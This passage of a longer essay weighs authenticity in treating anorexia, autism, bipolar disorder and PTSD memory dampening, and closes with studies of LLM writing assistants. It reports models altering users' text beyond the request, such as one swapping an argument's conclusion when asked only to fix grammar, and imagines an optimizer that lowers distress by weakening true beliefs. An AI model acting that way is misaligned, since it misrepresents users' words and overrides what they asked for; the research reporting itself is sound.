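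Gratitude afterward is weaker evidence than it appears, because Sledge was also content after the humanoids had operated on him. These women's gratitude is more credible because they could remember refusing and explain why they had changed their minds, and because some of those who agreed were still ill. But most of the women thought that forcing treatment when life was not in danger was neither desirable nor likely to produce real recovery. The researchers recruited through treatment centers, so they would have missed most people who avoid treatment altogether.

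### Four ways to sort the person from the illness

To compare the main philosophical accounts, suppose a doctor is treating Nora, who is 31. As a girl she was a serious runner and admired self-discipline. She has had anorexia since she was 15 and has arranged her life around it. She lives alone, exercises before work and says staying thin is how she knows she is disciplined. Her weight is low but stable. Twice, after months in the hospital had brought her weight up, she told her sister she wanted children and felt as if someone had let her out of a locked room. Both times she lost the weight again and said she had only been repeating what the staff wanted to hear. Now a research team is offering her deep brain stimulation to weaken her desire to be thin.

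Tan and colleagues have argued that valuing extreme thinness is a "pathological value". On this view, Nora's desire is inauthentic because it is part of the disorder, regardless of her history or how carefully she has thought about it. This gives a doctor clear guidance. But it also lets the doctor, rather than Nora, decide which of her values are really hers, and it contradicts the many patients who regard those values as their own.

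Jonathan Pugh, Hannah Maslen and Julian Savulescu offer an alternative in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*. They think a person's true self consists of the values and rational beliefs she holds that cohere, which roughly means that they are compatible with one another. They define valuing something as believing that it is good and that one has reason to pursue it. They borrow the idea of coherence from the philosopher Laura Waddell Ekstrom, who gives three reasons for identifying such values with the self: they tend to last, the person can defend them, and she is comfortable owning them.

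A person can still change radically on this account if the change makes sense to her in light of something she valued before and still values. Their example is Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol*. The ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised, which persuades him to stop being a miser because he already thought such a death would be bad. If a ghost had just switched off his love of money, the new Scrooge would have been more generous but perhaps not more authentic.

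To apply the test to Nora, her doctor should find out why she wants to be thin, whether her reasons have any basis in reality, how they fit with her other values and how far back they go. Pugh and his coauthors accept that someone who has been ill for many years may have built a coherent character around anorexia, and that the desire to be thin can then be authentically hers. Nora's case is harder, because the woman who wanted children may also have had a coherent set of values, and any value Nora might use to choose between the two sets belongs to one of them. Pugh and his coauthors acknowledge that their account gives no easy answer here.

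In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Continuity over Time, and the True Self* (2016), Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill argue that a person's true self depends on what she values now, even if that doesn't fit her past. For someone who has had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder for decades, keeping her compulsions might fit her life story best, but her true self might be better off without them. When a patient alternates between two mindsets, they suggest checking each against the range of values that people regard as open to reasonable disagreement. If only one mindset falls inside that range, it is probably closer to her true self. By this test, the Nora her sister met after the hospital stays would be the real one, because her wish for children falls inside the range and her wish to stay dangerously thin does not.

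Pugh and his coauthors object that authenticity is supposed to mean living in one's own way, so it is odd to measure it by other people's values. They also warn that the rule lets a doctor do what seems best for the patient and call it respect for her wishes. This is a real danger, especially since people already tend to assume that someone else's true self shares their values. The range Nyholm and O'Neill have in mind is wide, though, and would include a life without children or one with a great deal of running. A more serious limitation is that they discuss only patients who are sometimes inclined to accept care, so their rule doesn't cover someone who never wavers in refusing it.

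Erler and Hope (2014), in *Mental Disorder and the Concept of Authenticity*, criticize any account on which a trait becomes authentic because the person endorses it autonomously or wholeheartedly. If Nora asks which of her desires are really hers, it doesn't help to tell her that they will be whichever ones she commits to, because she is asking in order to decide what to commit to. They conclude that an adequate account needs significant elements of the true-self view, on which there is something for her to find out. This view fits how many patients talk, but it doesn't tell Nora how to find out which desires are hers. Pugh and his coauthors reply that their account can guide her without assuming a hidden essence, because she can trace each value back through the changes she has made for reasons. In *Further Reflections*, Nyholm and O'Neill also agree that people partly discover and partly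 create their true selves.

| Account | Nora as described | Nora if she had never wanted to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological value | Her desire to be thin is illness | Her desire to be thin is illness |
| Coherence over time | Unclear, because she has two sets of values | Her desire is quite possibly her own |
| Present values, checked against a reasonable range | The Nora who wanted children is her true self | The rule doesn't apply |
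| A true self to discover | There is an answer, but no agreed way to find it | The same |

The accounts differ most about patients who never waver. Coherence over time seems the most useful account, since it helps a doctor decide what to ask, but a long illness can itself produce coherence. If Nora first ate alone because company at meals frightened her, and then learned to love solitude, her solitude now supports her thinness only because her thinness led to it. A doctor should give such support little weight and consider what other support remains. For Nora, that is her admiration for discipline, which predates the anorexia. But discipline doesn't require starvation, and she could express it by training for races at a healthy weight. So the doctor can treat the discipline as hers and still try to change how she expresses it.

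Pugh and his coauthors describe a 70-year-old man with Parkinson's who became hypersexual under deep brain stimulation and was dismayed by it whenever the urge passed. His values were intact, so he could judge whether the treatment was worth it. They worry more about a patient who becomes apathetic and then wants to continue the treatment because she no longer cares what it does to her. The treatment offered to Nora aims directly at something she values, so its effect on her will partly determine what she thinks of it. Pugh and his coauthors think she could still make sense of the change afterward if she had consented because she wanted it.

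### An inauthentic wish can still count

Even if Nora's desire to be thin isn't authentic, her doctor may not be entitled to override it. Hope and his coauthors distinguish having an inauthentic wish from being unable to make decisions, and they don't think an inauthentic wish alone justifies treating someone who refuses.

Doctors disagree about how often anorexia takes away a patient's capacity to make appropriate decisions. In *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, Takimoto (2022) surveyed physicians who treat eating disorders and found that 23% in Japan, 32% in the United Kingdom and 35% in the United States believed that patients with anorexia lack this capacity. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study in which clinicians judged that 46 of 70 female patients had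 full capacity. But *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* found that 72% of psychiatrists agreed that refusing treatment is due to the anorexia and doesn't fully reflect the patient's true wishes. The samples were different, but together they suggest that many patients can pass a test of capacity while their psychiatrists still doubt that refusing treatment fully reflects the patients' wishes.

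Critics say the standard capacity tests miss pathological values. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* replies that it is circular to infer incapacity from the presence of anorexia. *The ability to value* adds that clinicians should not decide which values are correct. It recommends asking instead whether a patient can value things at all, and notes that conflicting values are normal for anyone facing a hard decision. This approach protects Nora from a doctor who just dislikes what she wants. It helps less when a patient is close to death, a situation in which even the patients in Tan and colleagues' study thought someone should step in.

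### Who would accept a cure?

People say that many different conditions are part of who they are. Anorexia can kill people who say this about it, and that one case makes it tempting to distrust anyone who says it about a diagnosis. Two research teams and one advocate working alone have asked people whether they would want their condition gone.

The largest survey comes from Autistic Not Weird, the website of an autistic teacher and advocate. In its 2022 results, 11,212 people, including 7,491 who are autistic, said how far they agreed with wanting a cure for autism. For *Comparison of the burden of illness for adults with ADHD*, researchers asked 108 adults with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in seven countries whether they would have it instantly "cured" or "taken away". In *On being and having*, interviewers asked people with bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of mania and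 depression, whether they would let someone remove it with a magic wand.

| Who answered | About whom | Would want it gone | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic people | Themselves | Under 10% | Over 80% |
| Autistic parents and caregivers | Their autistic relatives | 9% | 79% |
| Non-autistic parents and caregivers | Their autistic relatives | 26% | 52% |
| Adults with ADHD | Themselves | 28% | 35% |
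| People with bipolar disorder | Themselves | About half | About half |

The ADHD figures leave out 16% who were ambivalent and 21% who didn't answer. Many of the ambivalent people said ADHD was an important part of their personality, with both good and bad qualities.

The autism result is striking, but the respondents volunteered, and many heard about the survey through online groups for autistic people and their families, who may be unusually positive about autism. The survey also left out people who can't fill one in. The author replies that there is no reason to expect such people to hold the opposite opinion, and that autistic respondents who don't speak and have learning difficulties answered almost identically. The second point supports the author's case, but the first is weaker because the opinions of those left out could differ a lot without being the opposite.

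People who say no to a cure can also mean different things. One writer for the disability organization AAPD rejects a cure because it would reverse "a crucial part of my identity". Others may be thinking about what governments would do with a cure. In *A Survey-Based Study Investigating Opinions on Genetic Research Among Swedish Autistic Individuals*, 61% of autistic respondents worried to a large or very large extent about misuse of genetic research. In *Whose Expertise Is It?*, one autistic participant denied that autism was a disease but would still not withhold a cure from others.

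These averages can obscure the autistic people who do want a cure. In the Autistic Not Weird survey, 12.6% of autistic people who wanted a cure had learning disabilities, against 6.7% of all autistic respondents. Those who wanted a cure were also less likely to report creativity or special interests, so autism may have given them fewer of the things that others would hate to lose. *I Would Cure My Autism*, from Dispatches from the Autism Wars, says that a cure for adults is probably impossible, but that treatment might reduce particular symptoms such as sensory sensitivity. Such treatment is often a better offer than a cure, because a man who can't bear supermarket lighting may want help with that and no change to his interest in railways.

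The same goes for bipolar disorder. One participant would keep hers because "you would take part of my compassion". *Positive beliefs about mania held by individuals with bipolar disorder* cites a study in which 82% of 219 patients said they were creative during manic or milder hypomanic periods. Both claims are partly predictions about what treatment would remove, and a doctor can check them by treating gradually and watching what changes. The woman might lose her worst episodes and stay as compassionate as before, or she might lose some of her compassion, as she predicted.

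Non-autistic parents and caregivers were nearly three times as likely as autistic ones to want a cure for their autistic relative. Autistic Not Weird suggests that this is because autistic parents imagine curing a child as something like curing themselves, but it assumes, without measuring it, that the two groups' relatives were equally disabled. If the explanation is right, many people will approve of removing a trait mainly because they have never had it themselves.

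### Sour grapes and mere difference

A skeptic can say that people who turn down a cure came to like their condition only because they couldn't change it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster calls a preference adaptive when someone comes to hold it because the alternative is out of reach, without being aware of the process. His example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, and from learning. Someone who prefers the country after living in both the city and the country has learned something, while someone who prefers whichever one she is stuck in has adapted and will change her mind when she can move.

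This suggests making the alternative available to see whether the preference survives. The magic-wand question does so only hypothetically. Most autistic respondents turned down the imaginary cure, but that meant giving up nothing real, and someone whose preference was sour grapes might well have done the same. Deafness provides a better test because cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve electrically, give many deaf people some access to sound. Some deaf adults who could have an implant decline, often because they already have a full life in a signing community. Their refusal is harder to dismiss as sour grapes, but it isn't quite a refusal of hearing, since implants don't restore normal hearing and take a lot of practice to use.

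In the autism survey, teenagers and adults mostly liked being autistic, while children under 13 were more divided, with 44% liking it and 31% not. This could be because people discover what is good about being autistic as they grow up, or because they get used to something they can't change. The survey included only 32 children, so the age difference may also be due to chance.

Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that physical disability is a mere difference, meaning it doesn't by itself make someone worse off overall, although it can make particular things harder and other people's prejudice can make it much worse. Disabled people often say that their lives are good. Barnes replies to the skeptic that dismissing this as adaptation to a bad condition assumes that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute. A gay man in a hostile town may also say that he wouldn't want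 to be straight, and few people now would explain this as adaptation. To treat the deaf woman's statement differently, the skeptic needs a separate reason to believe that deafness is bad for her.

This seems right as far as it goes, and it shows how anorexia differs. With anorexia the separate reasons exist, because starvation kills people and many patients revise their own judgment once they have eaten enough. Nora also doesn't fit Elster's fable, because her illness changed what she wanted directly, while food stayed within her reach. Barnes limits her argument to physical disability, so it shouldn't be used to defend starvation.

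Autism is closer to Barnes's cases. In the 2022 survey, nearly 90% of autistic respondents said that other people's attitudes to autism made their lives difficult, while fewer than 60%, though still a majority, blamed autism itself. Some people find that autism makes their lives worse on the whole. Barnes's view allows for this, since a trait can be neutral in general but bad for a particular person in her circumstances. So a helper can't use that view to decide for someone who asks for treatment.

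Critics of Barnes ask why it would be wrong to make someone deaf if deafness is a mere difference. Part of her answer is that changing people without their consent interferes with their lives, and that any big transition is difficult, even between two equally good conditions. This also applies to cures. A man who has been deaf for 40 years has friends, a language and perhaps a job that depend on his deafness. A participant with ADHD in Canada similarly said that the wand might be good for children, but "as an adult now I've learned to live with it". So someone can reasonably refuse a cure now and still wish she had never had the condition.

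A deaf baby can't say whether deafness is part of who she is. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and cochlear implants help most with spoken language when surgeons fit them early, so the parents can't wait until the child is old enough to be asked. Teaching her a sign language as well would at least give her more choice later.

### Ordinary flaws

Some people who stutter defend their stutter as part of who they are. People also defend traits that no doctor would diagnose, such as stubbornness, untidiness or a sharp tongue. An optimizer with a long list of small improvements might remove these traits one by one, and each removal could look harmless.

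The philosopher Susan Wolf's "Moral Saints" (1982) gives a reason to object to the end result. It imagines someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and argues that this isn't a life people should want for themselves or their friends. The saint has no time to practice the oboe or work on her tennis, because someone always needs her help more. She also can't enjoy a cynical joke, because she has to look for the best in people. Wolf argues that moral goodness is one of several things that make a person admirable, and that maximizing it leaves no room for the others. This is much like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which an optimizer drives down whatever its objective omits.

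Wolf's argument is about perfection, so it isn't a reason to keep any particular flaw. A man whose temper frightens his children is far from sainthood, and he would still have plenty of faults without it. The argument does give a helper some reason to look at the total effect of its improvements as well as at each one.

In four studies published in 2012, Peter Koval, Simon Laham, Nick Haslam and colleagues found that people saw their own group's flaws as more a part of human nature than other groups' flaws, especially when something threatened their group's identity. This is weak support for leaving flaws alone. People seem to have been making excuses for their own group, and a trait can be typically human without being part of what makes someone the particular person she is. Procrastination is common, for example, but most people would lose the habit without feeling any less themselves.

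Evidence specific to the person would be more convincing. Sam missed his rough edges, and his style had shaped how he lived for years. If a woman's friends love her bluntness and she relies on it in her work as an editor, removing it would also change her friendships and her work. But if she is blunt only when she hasn't slept, she might just need more sleep.

### Questions that separate the cases

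Someone deciding about a disputed trait can start with four questions. The table lists typical answers, but individuals will differ.

| | Did she have relevant values before it? | Does she still defend it when the symptoms lift? | Who bears the cost? | Can she go back after a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anorexia | Usually | Often not | Mostly the patient, sometimes with her life | Usually, and many relapse |
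| Bipolar disorder | Often | About half might, if asked between episodes | The patient and her family | Often, by changing medication |
| Autism | There is no earlier self | It doesn't lift | Varies, and depends partly on other people | Depends on the kind of support |
| Deafness from birth | There is no earlier self | It doesn't lift | Depends partly on who around her signs | She can switch off an implant, but not repeat early childhood |
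| Quick temper | Often unclear | Ask him when he is calm | Mostly the people he shouts at | Yes, if the treatment is a pill he can stop |

The first two questions work well for an illness that begins later in life or comes in episodes. A doctor can ask someone with bipolar disorder between episodes, when some patients also write down how they want others to treat them during the next episode. The questions have no answer for people who have been autistic or deaf all their lives. If anything, this should make a helper more careful rather than more doubtful of them, because there is no earlier person for a cure to restore.

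The third question matters because a trait can be part of someone and still be unfair to others. A man who sincerely identifies with his temper has shown that it is part of who he is, but his children may need him to control it. When nearly all the harm falls on the person who has the trait, her own view should count for more.

The last question affects how sure a helper needs to be. The earlier comparison between *R*, the harm of wrongful removal, and *K*, the harm of wrongful retention, assumed that a trait is either part of someone or an affliction, but not both. Suppose Nora's doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that her desire to be thin is only part of her, 40% that it is only an affliction, and 50% that it is both. Changing the desire does harm *R* if it is part of her, so the expected harm is (0.1 + 0.5)*R* = 0.6*R*. Leaving it does harm *K* if it is an affliction, so the expected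 harm is (0.4 + 0.5)*K* = 0.9*K*. If the change is permanent and *R* is twice *K*, the expected harm of changing the desire is 1.2*K*, which is more than 0.9*K*, so the doctor should leave the desire alone. If Nora could reverse the change, and this reduced *R* to equal *K*, the expected harm would be only 0.6*K* and the change would be worth offering.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why knowing that a trait is part of someone doesn't settle whether to treat it. They apply only if Nora isn't about to die. If she were, *K* would be very large, and feeding her would leave her able to reconsider later, whereas death would be irreversible. The women in Tan and colleagues' study saw it this way.

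For Nora as she is now, a trial of stimulation is reversible only if she would be free to end it and still able to want to end it. Pugh and his coauthors recommend that patients reflect on such changes over some time, both with the stimulator on and with it off. If Nora approves of the change in both states, her doctor has fairly good evidence that it suits her. If she always prefers whichever state she is in, the trial has only given her a quicker way to move between the two sets of values she already had.

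## Deciding whether to weaken a painful memory

Nora could ask the clinic to switch her stimulator off, but someone who weakens a memory may be unable to get it back and so has even more reason to be careful.

The people most likely to face this decision have post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which memories of a terrifying event keep intruding and the person avoids whatever might trigger them. Even a memory that seems only to cause suffering may explain why a woman chose her career, or be the main evidence against the man who attacked her.

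### How recall makes a memory changeable

The brain takes time to store a new memory. According to the theory of reconsolidation, recalling an old memory can make it unstable again for a while, and the brain then has to make new proteins to store it a second time. A drug that interferes with this second storage might therefore weaken a memory that is years old.

Most of the research uses propranolol, a common treatment for high blood pressure and migraine. It blocks receptors for noradrenaline, a chemical that helps strengthen emotional memories. Researchers hope that someone who takes it around the time of recall will keep the facts and lose some of the fear. In exposure therapy, a patient instead confronts the memory until it frightens her less. *A brief treatment for veterans with PTSD* explains that exposure leaves the original memory intact, so the fear can come back.

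Early laboratory results were encouraging. Merel Kindt's group in Amsterdam taught volunteers to fear a harmless signal. After recalling the signal while on propranolol, the volunteers startled less at it but still knew what it had meant. The group later had trouble repeating this. *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation* (Bos, Beckers and Kindt, 2014) found no reduction in fear among 44 people, and *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues, 2022) could not reproduce one of the group's earlier findings.

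One explanation is that recall doesn't always make a memory unstable, but this is hard to test if the only sign of instability is that the drug worked. What happens after treatment may matter too. In *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention*, a 2025 study of people with spider phobia, a lasting reduction in fear depended on meeting a spider again within days of treatment.

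It is also unclear whether propranolol changes what the brain has stored. *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* (Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues, 2019) notes that animals given stronger drugs can recover a lost memory after another dose. In those cases the memory was presumably still there but harder to reach.

### Trials in people with PTSD

*Pharmacological enhancement of exposure-based treatment in PTSD* describes an early trial in which 19 patients took propranolol or a placebo just after recalling their trauma. A week later, those who had taken propranolol reacted less strongly when they imagined the event. Wood, Rosasco and colleagues then reported three further studies, all negative, in *Pharmacological blockade of memory reconsolidation in posttraumatic stress disorder*.

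Brunet (2018), in *Reduction of PTSD Symptoms With Pre-Reactivation Propranolol Therapy*, tested repeated treatment. Sixty adults with long-standing PTSD took propranolol or a placebo 90 minutes before recalling the traumatic event, once a week for six weeks. They wrote a short first-person, present-tense account of the worst moments and read it aloud in later sessions. By the end, the propranolol group scored 11.5 points better than the placebo group on a clinician's rating and about 14.6 points better on the patients' own symptom checklist, which runs from 17 to 85.

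Roullet, Vaiva and colleagues (2021), in *Traumatic memory reactivation with or without propranolol for PTSD*, repeated the procedure with 66 adults in France and found no such advantage. Checklist scores fell by 17.1 points with propranolol and 18.9 with the placebo. A week after treatment, 61% of the propranolol group and 66% of the placebo group no longer had PTSD. (The abstract says that symptoms decreased by 39.28% and 34.48%, but those figures match the shares of patients who still had the diagnosis.)

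The two trials differed mainly in their placebo groups, since Brunet's placebo patients had improved by only 5 points. Roullet and colleagues suggest that recalling the event six times worked as a form of exposure, and that sympathetic staff and a safe setting helped. They also note that half of the patients in Brunet's trial did not complete all six sessions or were excluded, which is a good reason to give that trial less weight. In their own trial, only about one in eight patients dropped out during treatment.

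There was one hint that propranolol helped. Among patients with the most severe symptoms, scores kept falling for three months after propranolol but rose after the placebo. Still, this was an exploratory analysis of 33 people, and the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol in the prevention and treatment*, pooled seven trials and found an overall benefit. But they combined trials that gave propranolol within hours of an accident with trials in people who had been ill for months or years. One of the seven compared propranolol with an antidepressant. The pooled result therefore can't show whether propranolol adds any benefit to recalling the memory.

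The newest trials mostly suggest that treatments based on reconsolidation work about as well as the alternatives, and perhaps faster. *Feasibility, Effectiveness, and Cost-utility of Implementing a Reconsolidation-Based Trauma Treatment* (Brunet, Durand-Zaleski and Maatoug, 2025) reports on 332 adults who chose between recall with propranolol and the usual treatment after the 2015 Paris terrorist attacks. The propranolol group was about 5 points ahead at week 7. After a year, scores had fallen by 38.1 points with propranolol and 35.0 with the usual treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because patients chose their own treatment, the groups may also have differed from the start.

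In *Direct comparison of reconsolidation of traumatic memories and prolonged exposure therapy*, Roy, Bellini and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 94 current and retired service members to one of the two talking therapies. Symptoms fell by almost exactly the same amount with each, though more people responded early to the one based on reconsolidation. A Belgian trial, listed as still recruiting in CTIS's *Evaluation of the effectiveness of the reconsolidation therapy in a clinical population*, is designed to compare propranolol therapy with prolonged exposure in 68 patients.

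Another approach uses a video game instead of the drug. Patients briefly recall the event and then play something like Tetris, which may compete with intrusive images for limited visual memory. *Visuospatial imagery-competing task interventions for reducing intrusive memories following real-world trauma* (Allahim, Alsallal and colleagues, 2026) pooled five trials with 359 people and found about seven fewer intrusive memories a week. It describes the method as promising but not established. A separate trial in people with chronic PTSD found no benefit.

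### What present methods can and cannot erase

No current method can reliably erase or rewrite a person's memory of a particular event. Leuenberger describes experiments in which researchers used light to switch selected memories on and off, but these were done in animals with genetically modified neurons. In people, treatment can make a memory less upsetting and less intrusive, but the evidence that propranolol helps with this is weak.

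Treatment seems to change how a memory feels. In *Specific properties changes of traumatic memory in PTSD patients after multiple reactivations*, Taïb, Birmes and colleagues (2025) asked 46 patients 19 questions about their trauma memory before and after six weeks of recall. Answers did not differ between patients given propranolol and those given placebo. In both groups, patients whose symptoms improved more also reported less intense emotion and less of a sense of returning to the past.

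A patient's own ratings can't show whether her memory is still accurate. *Propranolol, post-traumatic stress disorder, and intensive care* cites an experiment in which propranolol after recall made people's memory of negative images less accurate but didn't affect their memory of neutral ones. The result should concern anyone who may have to testify, although remembering pictures in a laboratory is very different from remembering an assault.

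### Is it wrong to dull a memory?

In *Beyond Therapy*, the US President's Council on Bioethics (2003) imagined someone who takes propranolol immediately after seeing a murder. The witness might later say, "Yes, I was there. But it wasn't so terrible." People judge an event partly by how they feel when they remember it, so the Council feared that dulling the feeling would also dull the judgment. It accepted that some memories ruin lives and that drugs could help, but it worried that people would also take the drugs for ordinary grief and guilt, and lose the chance to work those experiences into their narrative identity.

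Part of this case depended on timing, because the Council mainly discussed drugs taken within hours of an event, before anyone could know who would become ill. In one emergency-department study that Li and colleagues describe, 6 of 20 people on a placebo had PTSD a month later. Treating all 20 would have meant dulling the memories of 14 people who would have avoided PTSD anyway. Reconsolidation treatment largely avoids this problem, because doctors can wait and offer it only to people who are already ill.

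The worry about truth applies at any time, but it would also count against psychotherapy. *Manipulating Human Memory Through Reconsolidation* points out that psychotherapy routinely affects memories as well. A veteran who can describe an ambush calmly after therapy hasn't necessarily decided that ambushes are tolerable. PTSD can itself mislead people, as when a man feels in mortal danger at the supermarket. A better test is what the person believes after treatment. If the witness remembers the murder calmly and still thinks it was terrible, it is hard to see what truth has been lost.

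The legal scholar Adam Kolber answered the Council in *Therapeutic Forgetting* (2006). He defended a "freedom of memory", which includes people's right to protect their mental health by dampening a memory, even if this makes them less useful as witnesses. The Council had already said that society should not force survivors to endure painful memories for everyone else's benefit. It also thought that communities have an obligation to remember events such as the Holocaust, and that this obligation falls unfairly on the people who lived through them. Kolber and the Council therefore both oppose forcing survivors to keep their memories, and differ more about what survivors ought to choose.

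In "The Normativity of Memory Modification" (2008), S. Matthew Liao and Anders Sandberg write that memories help people know the truth, understand themselves, respond fittingly to wrongs, act as agents and meet their obligations. They leave the choice to modify a memory to the individual, provided that it doesn't harm her or others in certain ways and that she has no duty to keep the memory. A doctor can use their list to ask what a memory does for a patient before weakening it.

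In 2011, Alexandre Erler asked when changing a memory threatens authenticity. His example is Liz, who uses memory modification to cope with having been bullied at school. Erler favors a version of the true-self account, so he worries that the treatment could take Liz away from who she really is. Leuenberger uses the same example to ask whether Liz could still make sense of her life. If Liz had since founded an anti-bullying campaign and then forgot the bullying, she would no longer know one of her reasons for caring about the campaign, but if she lost only the mental images and the sadness, she would still know why she had started it. Changing the memory soon after she left school would be less disruptive, because fewer of her later decisions would depend on it.

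A memory can also stop feeling like one's own. Leuenberger describes R.B., who after an accident could picture himself studying with friends and knew it had happened to him, but felt as if someone else had described the scene. Leuenberger thinks such memories no longer shape a person's experience in the same way, though R.B.'s life story was not made false by the change.

Leuenberger worries more about people who want to forget what they did than those who want to forget what they suffered, because actions reveal a person's values. If Lady Macbeth erased the memory of her part in the king's murder, she would no longer know what she is capable of. The Council adds that the person with the most to gain from blocking the memory of an evil act may be the one who committed it.

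### Would people take the drug?

Newman, Berkowitz and colleagues (2011), in *Attitudes about memory dampening drugs depend on context and country*, asked Americans and New Zealanders to imagine being assaulted, some as soldiers on a peacekeeping mission and others as restaurant managers walking home. Participants then said whether they should have access to a drug that would dampen the memory, and whether they would use it. They were generally against it, though Americans who imagined being soldiers favored access more than those who imagined being civilians.

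People who have PTSD may feel differently. In Paris, 262 of the 332 patients, almost four in five, chose the treatment with propranolol. They may have chosen it for its six short sessions rather than to change a memory, so this doesn't show that they approved of memory dampening in general. But it is a good reason not to refuse a patient the treatment just because healthy people say they wouldn't want it.

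### A survivor who is also a witness

Suppose a man attacks Ruth, a nurse, in her hospital's parking garage. Eight months later she has PTSD. She panics when she hears footsteps behind her, and she blames herself for not fighting harder. She is the only person who saw the man's face, and his trial is four months away. Since the attack she has organized colleagues to walk to their cars together and has been pressing the hospital for better lights. A clinic offers her six sessions in which she would recall the attack while on propranolol, and it will judge the result by her distress score.

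| Part of the memory | What it includes for Ruth | What a lower distress score could hide |
|---|---|---|
| The fact | The man's face, what he said, the order of events | Details that have faded or changed |
| The feeling | Panic at footsteps, and anger at the man | She has lost the anger along with the panic |
| The lesson | The garage is dangerous, and she should have fought harder | She has stopped worrying about the garage but still blames herself |
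| The duty to others | Testifying, and making the garage safer for her colleagues | She has given up on both |

Ruth should give the police a full recorded statement before treatment starts, just as a patient might store her gut microbes before taking antibiotics. *Impact of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Management Through Reconsolidation Therapy on Fibromyalgia Syndrome* explains that patients may revise their written account during the six weeks to add distressing details that have come back to them. This may be good therapy, but a defense lawyer could ask which details Ruth remembered before it began. The recording wouldn't fully replace her memory, since the court may also want to question her in person.

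She could also do the sessions without propranolol. Roullet and colleagues' results suggest she would probably improve about as much, and she would avoid whatever risk the drug poses to accuracy. Postponing all treatment until after the trial seems worse, because she would face four more months of panic and might then be too frightened to testify. *Disembodied neurorights* notes that memory modification might even help victims and witnesses cooperate with an investigation.

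The clinic should treat her two lessons differently. Her self-blame is unfair to her and makes her miserable, so losing it would be a clear gain. Her belief that the garage is dangerous is true and useful, even though it upsets her. An optimizer that only lowered distress would have reason to weaken both, because both upset her.

It could also do harm without changing her memory. Testifying means facing the man and answering hostile questions, which will probably raise her distress for a while. A program that advised her only on how to feel better would tell her to stay home. If she did, and the man went free, her score might still be excellent.

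Ruth may decide not to testify. On Kolber's view she is entitled to put her health first, but the clinic should make sure she has considered the man's other possible victims and isn't deciding out of panic. It should also ask her before the first session what she wants to keep, which might include her anger. Her sister could help check afterward whether Ruth has kept those things. Relatives seem to notice moral change more than memory loss, so her sister might miss a faded detail but would probably notice if Ruth stopped caring whether the other nurses got to their cars safely.

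## Editing a person's words or speech without removing their voice

Ruth could also lose part of her account without any treatment, if she asked a writing assistant to tidy up her statement for the police. The assistant might correct her spelling, but it might also treat her doubt and anger as noise, turning "I think he said" into "he said" or replacing her short, angry sentences with calm ones.

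Most writing has lower stakes than a police statement, but people ask for help editing it all the time. Several studies published in 2026 measured how that help changes their words.

### What assistants change when asked to improve a text

Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote alone, and 55 could use OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Twenty-seven of the 55 had it write a large part of the essay. Compared with people who wrote alone, these 27 rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. The share of their essays that took no side was also 68.9% higher.

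That last figure may exaggerate the program's effect. Access to the program was random, but the 27 chose to rely on it, and people with no strong opinion about money may have been the most willing to hand over the job.

A second experiment avoids this problem. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's own.

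The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% when asked for a general revision, and still cut them by 31% to 56% when asked for minimal edits. The models' edits tended to replace personal experience with impersonal argument. One student's mention of the film *Back to the Future* became "futuristic fiction".

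Some edits also changed the student's argument. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. It swapped the two sides of the comparison and deleted "perhaps". The expert's comments may explain some of the rewriting, because they often asked for more than corrections. But the models changed the essays' emotional language even more when they worked without the comments.

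The best evidence on personal stories comes from *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026). Van Nuenen used three newer models to rewrite 300 first-person accounts, averaging 244 words, from sources such as Reddit and oral histories. Each model rewrote every account under three different instructions, producing 2,700 rewrites. The study tracked 13 features of style, including contractions, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. The table shows the average effect size, which is roughly the change in a feature divided by how much that feature normally varies. By convention, 0.8 is large.

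| Instruction | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the story, preserving its meaning | 0.60 | 1.29 | 1.45 | 1.11 |
| Rewrite the story | 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.57 | 1.16 |
| Improve it, preserving the author's voice and emotional tone | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

Asking a model to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change by 32%. It worked best on what the models add, shrinking the increases in emotional words and word length by about 55%. It shrank the loss of first-person pronouns and of small words such as "the" and "of" by only 10% to 15%, though contractions mostly survived. In one case the request backfired, and Claude added "Something inside me shifted" to someone's plain account of messaging a stranger who seemed upset.

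First-person pronouns fell by only about 9% under the first instruction, far less than pronouns did in the student essays. The size of the loss therefore depends a lot on the text and the model, and the newest models may do better. Still, all three models moved all 13 features in the same direction, so a quirk of one company's product is unlikely to explain the changes.

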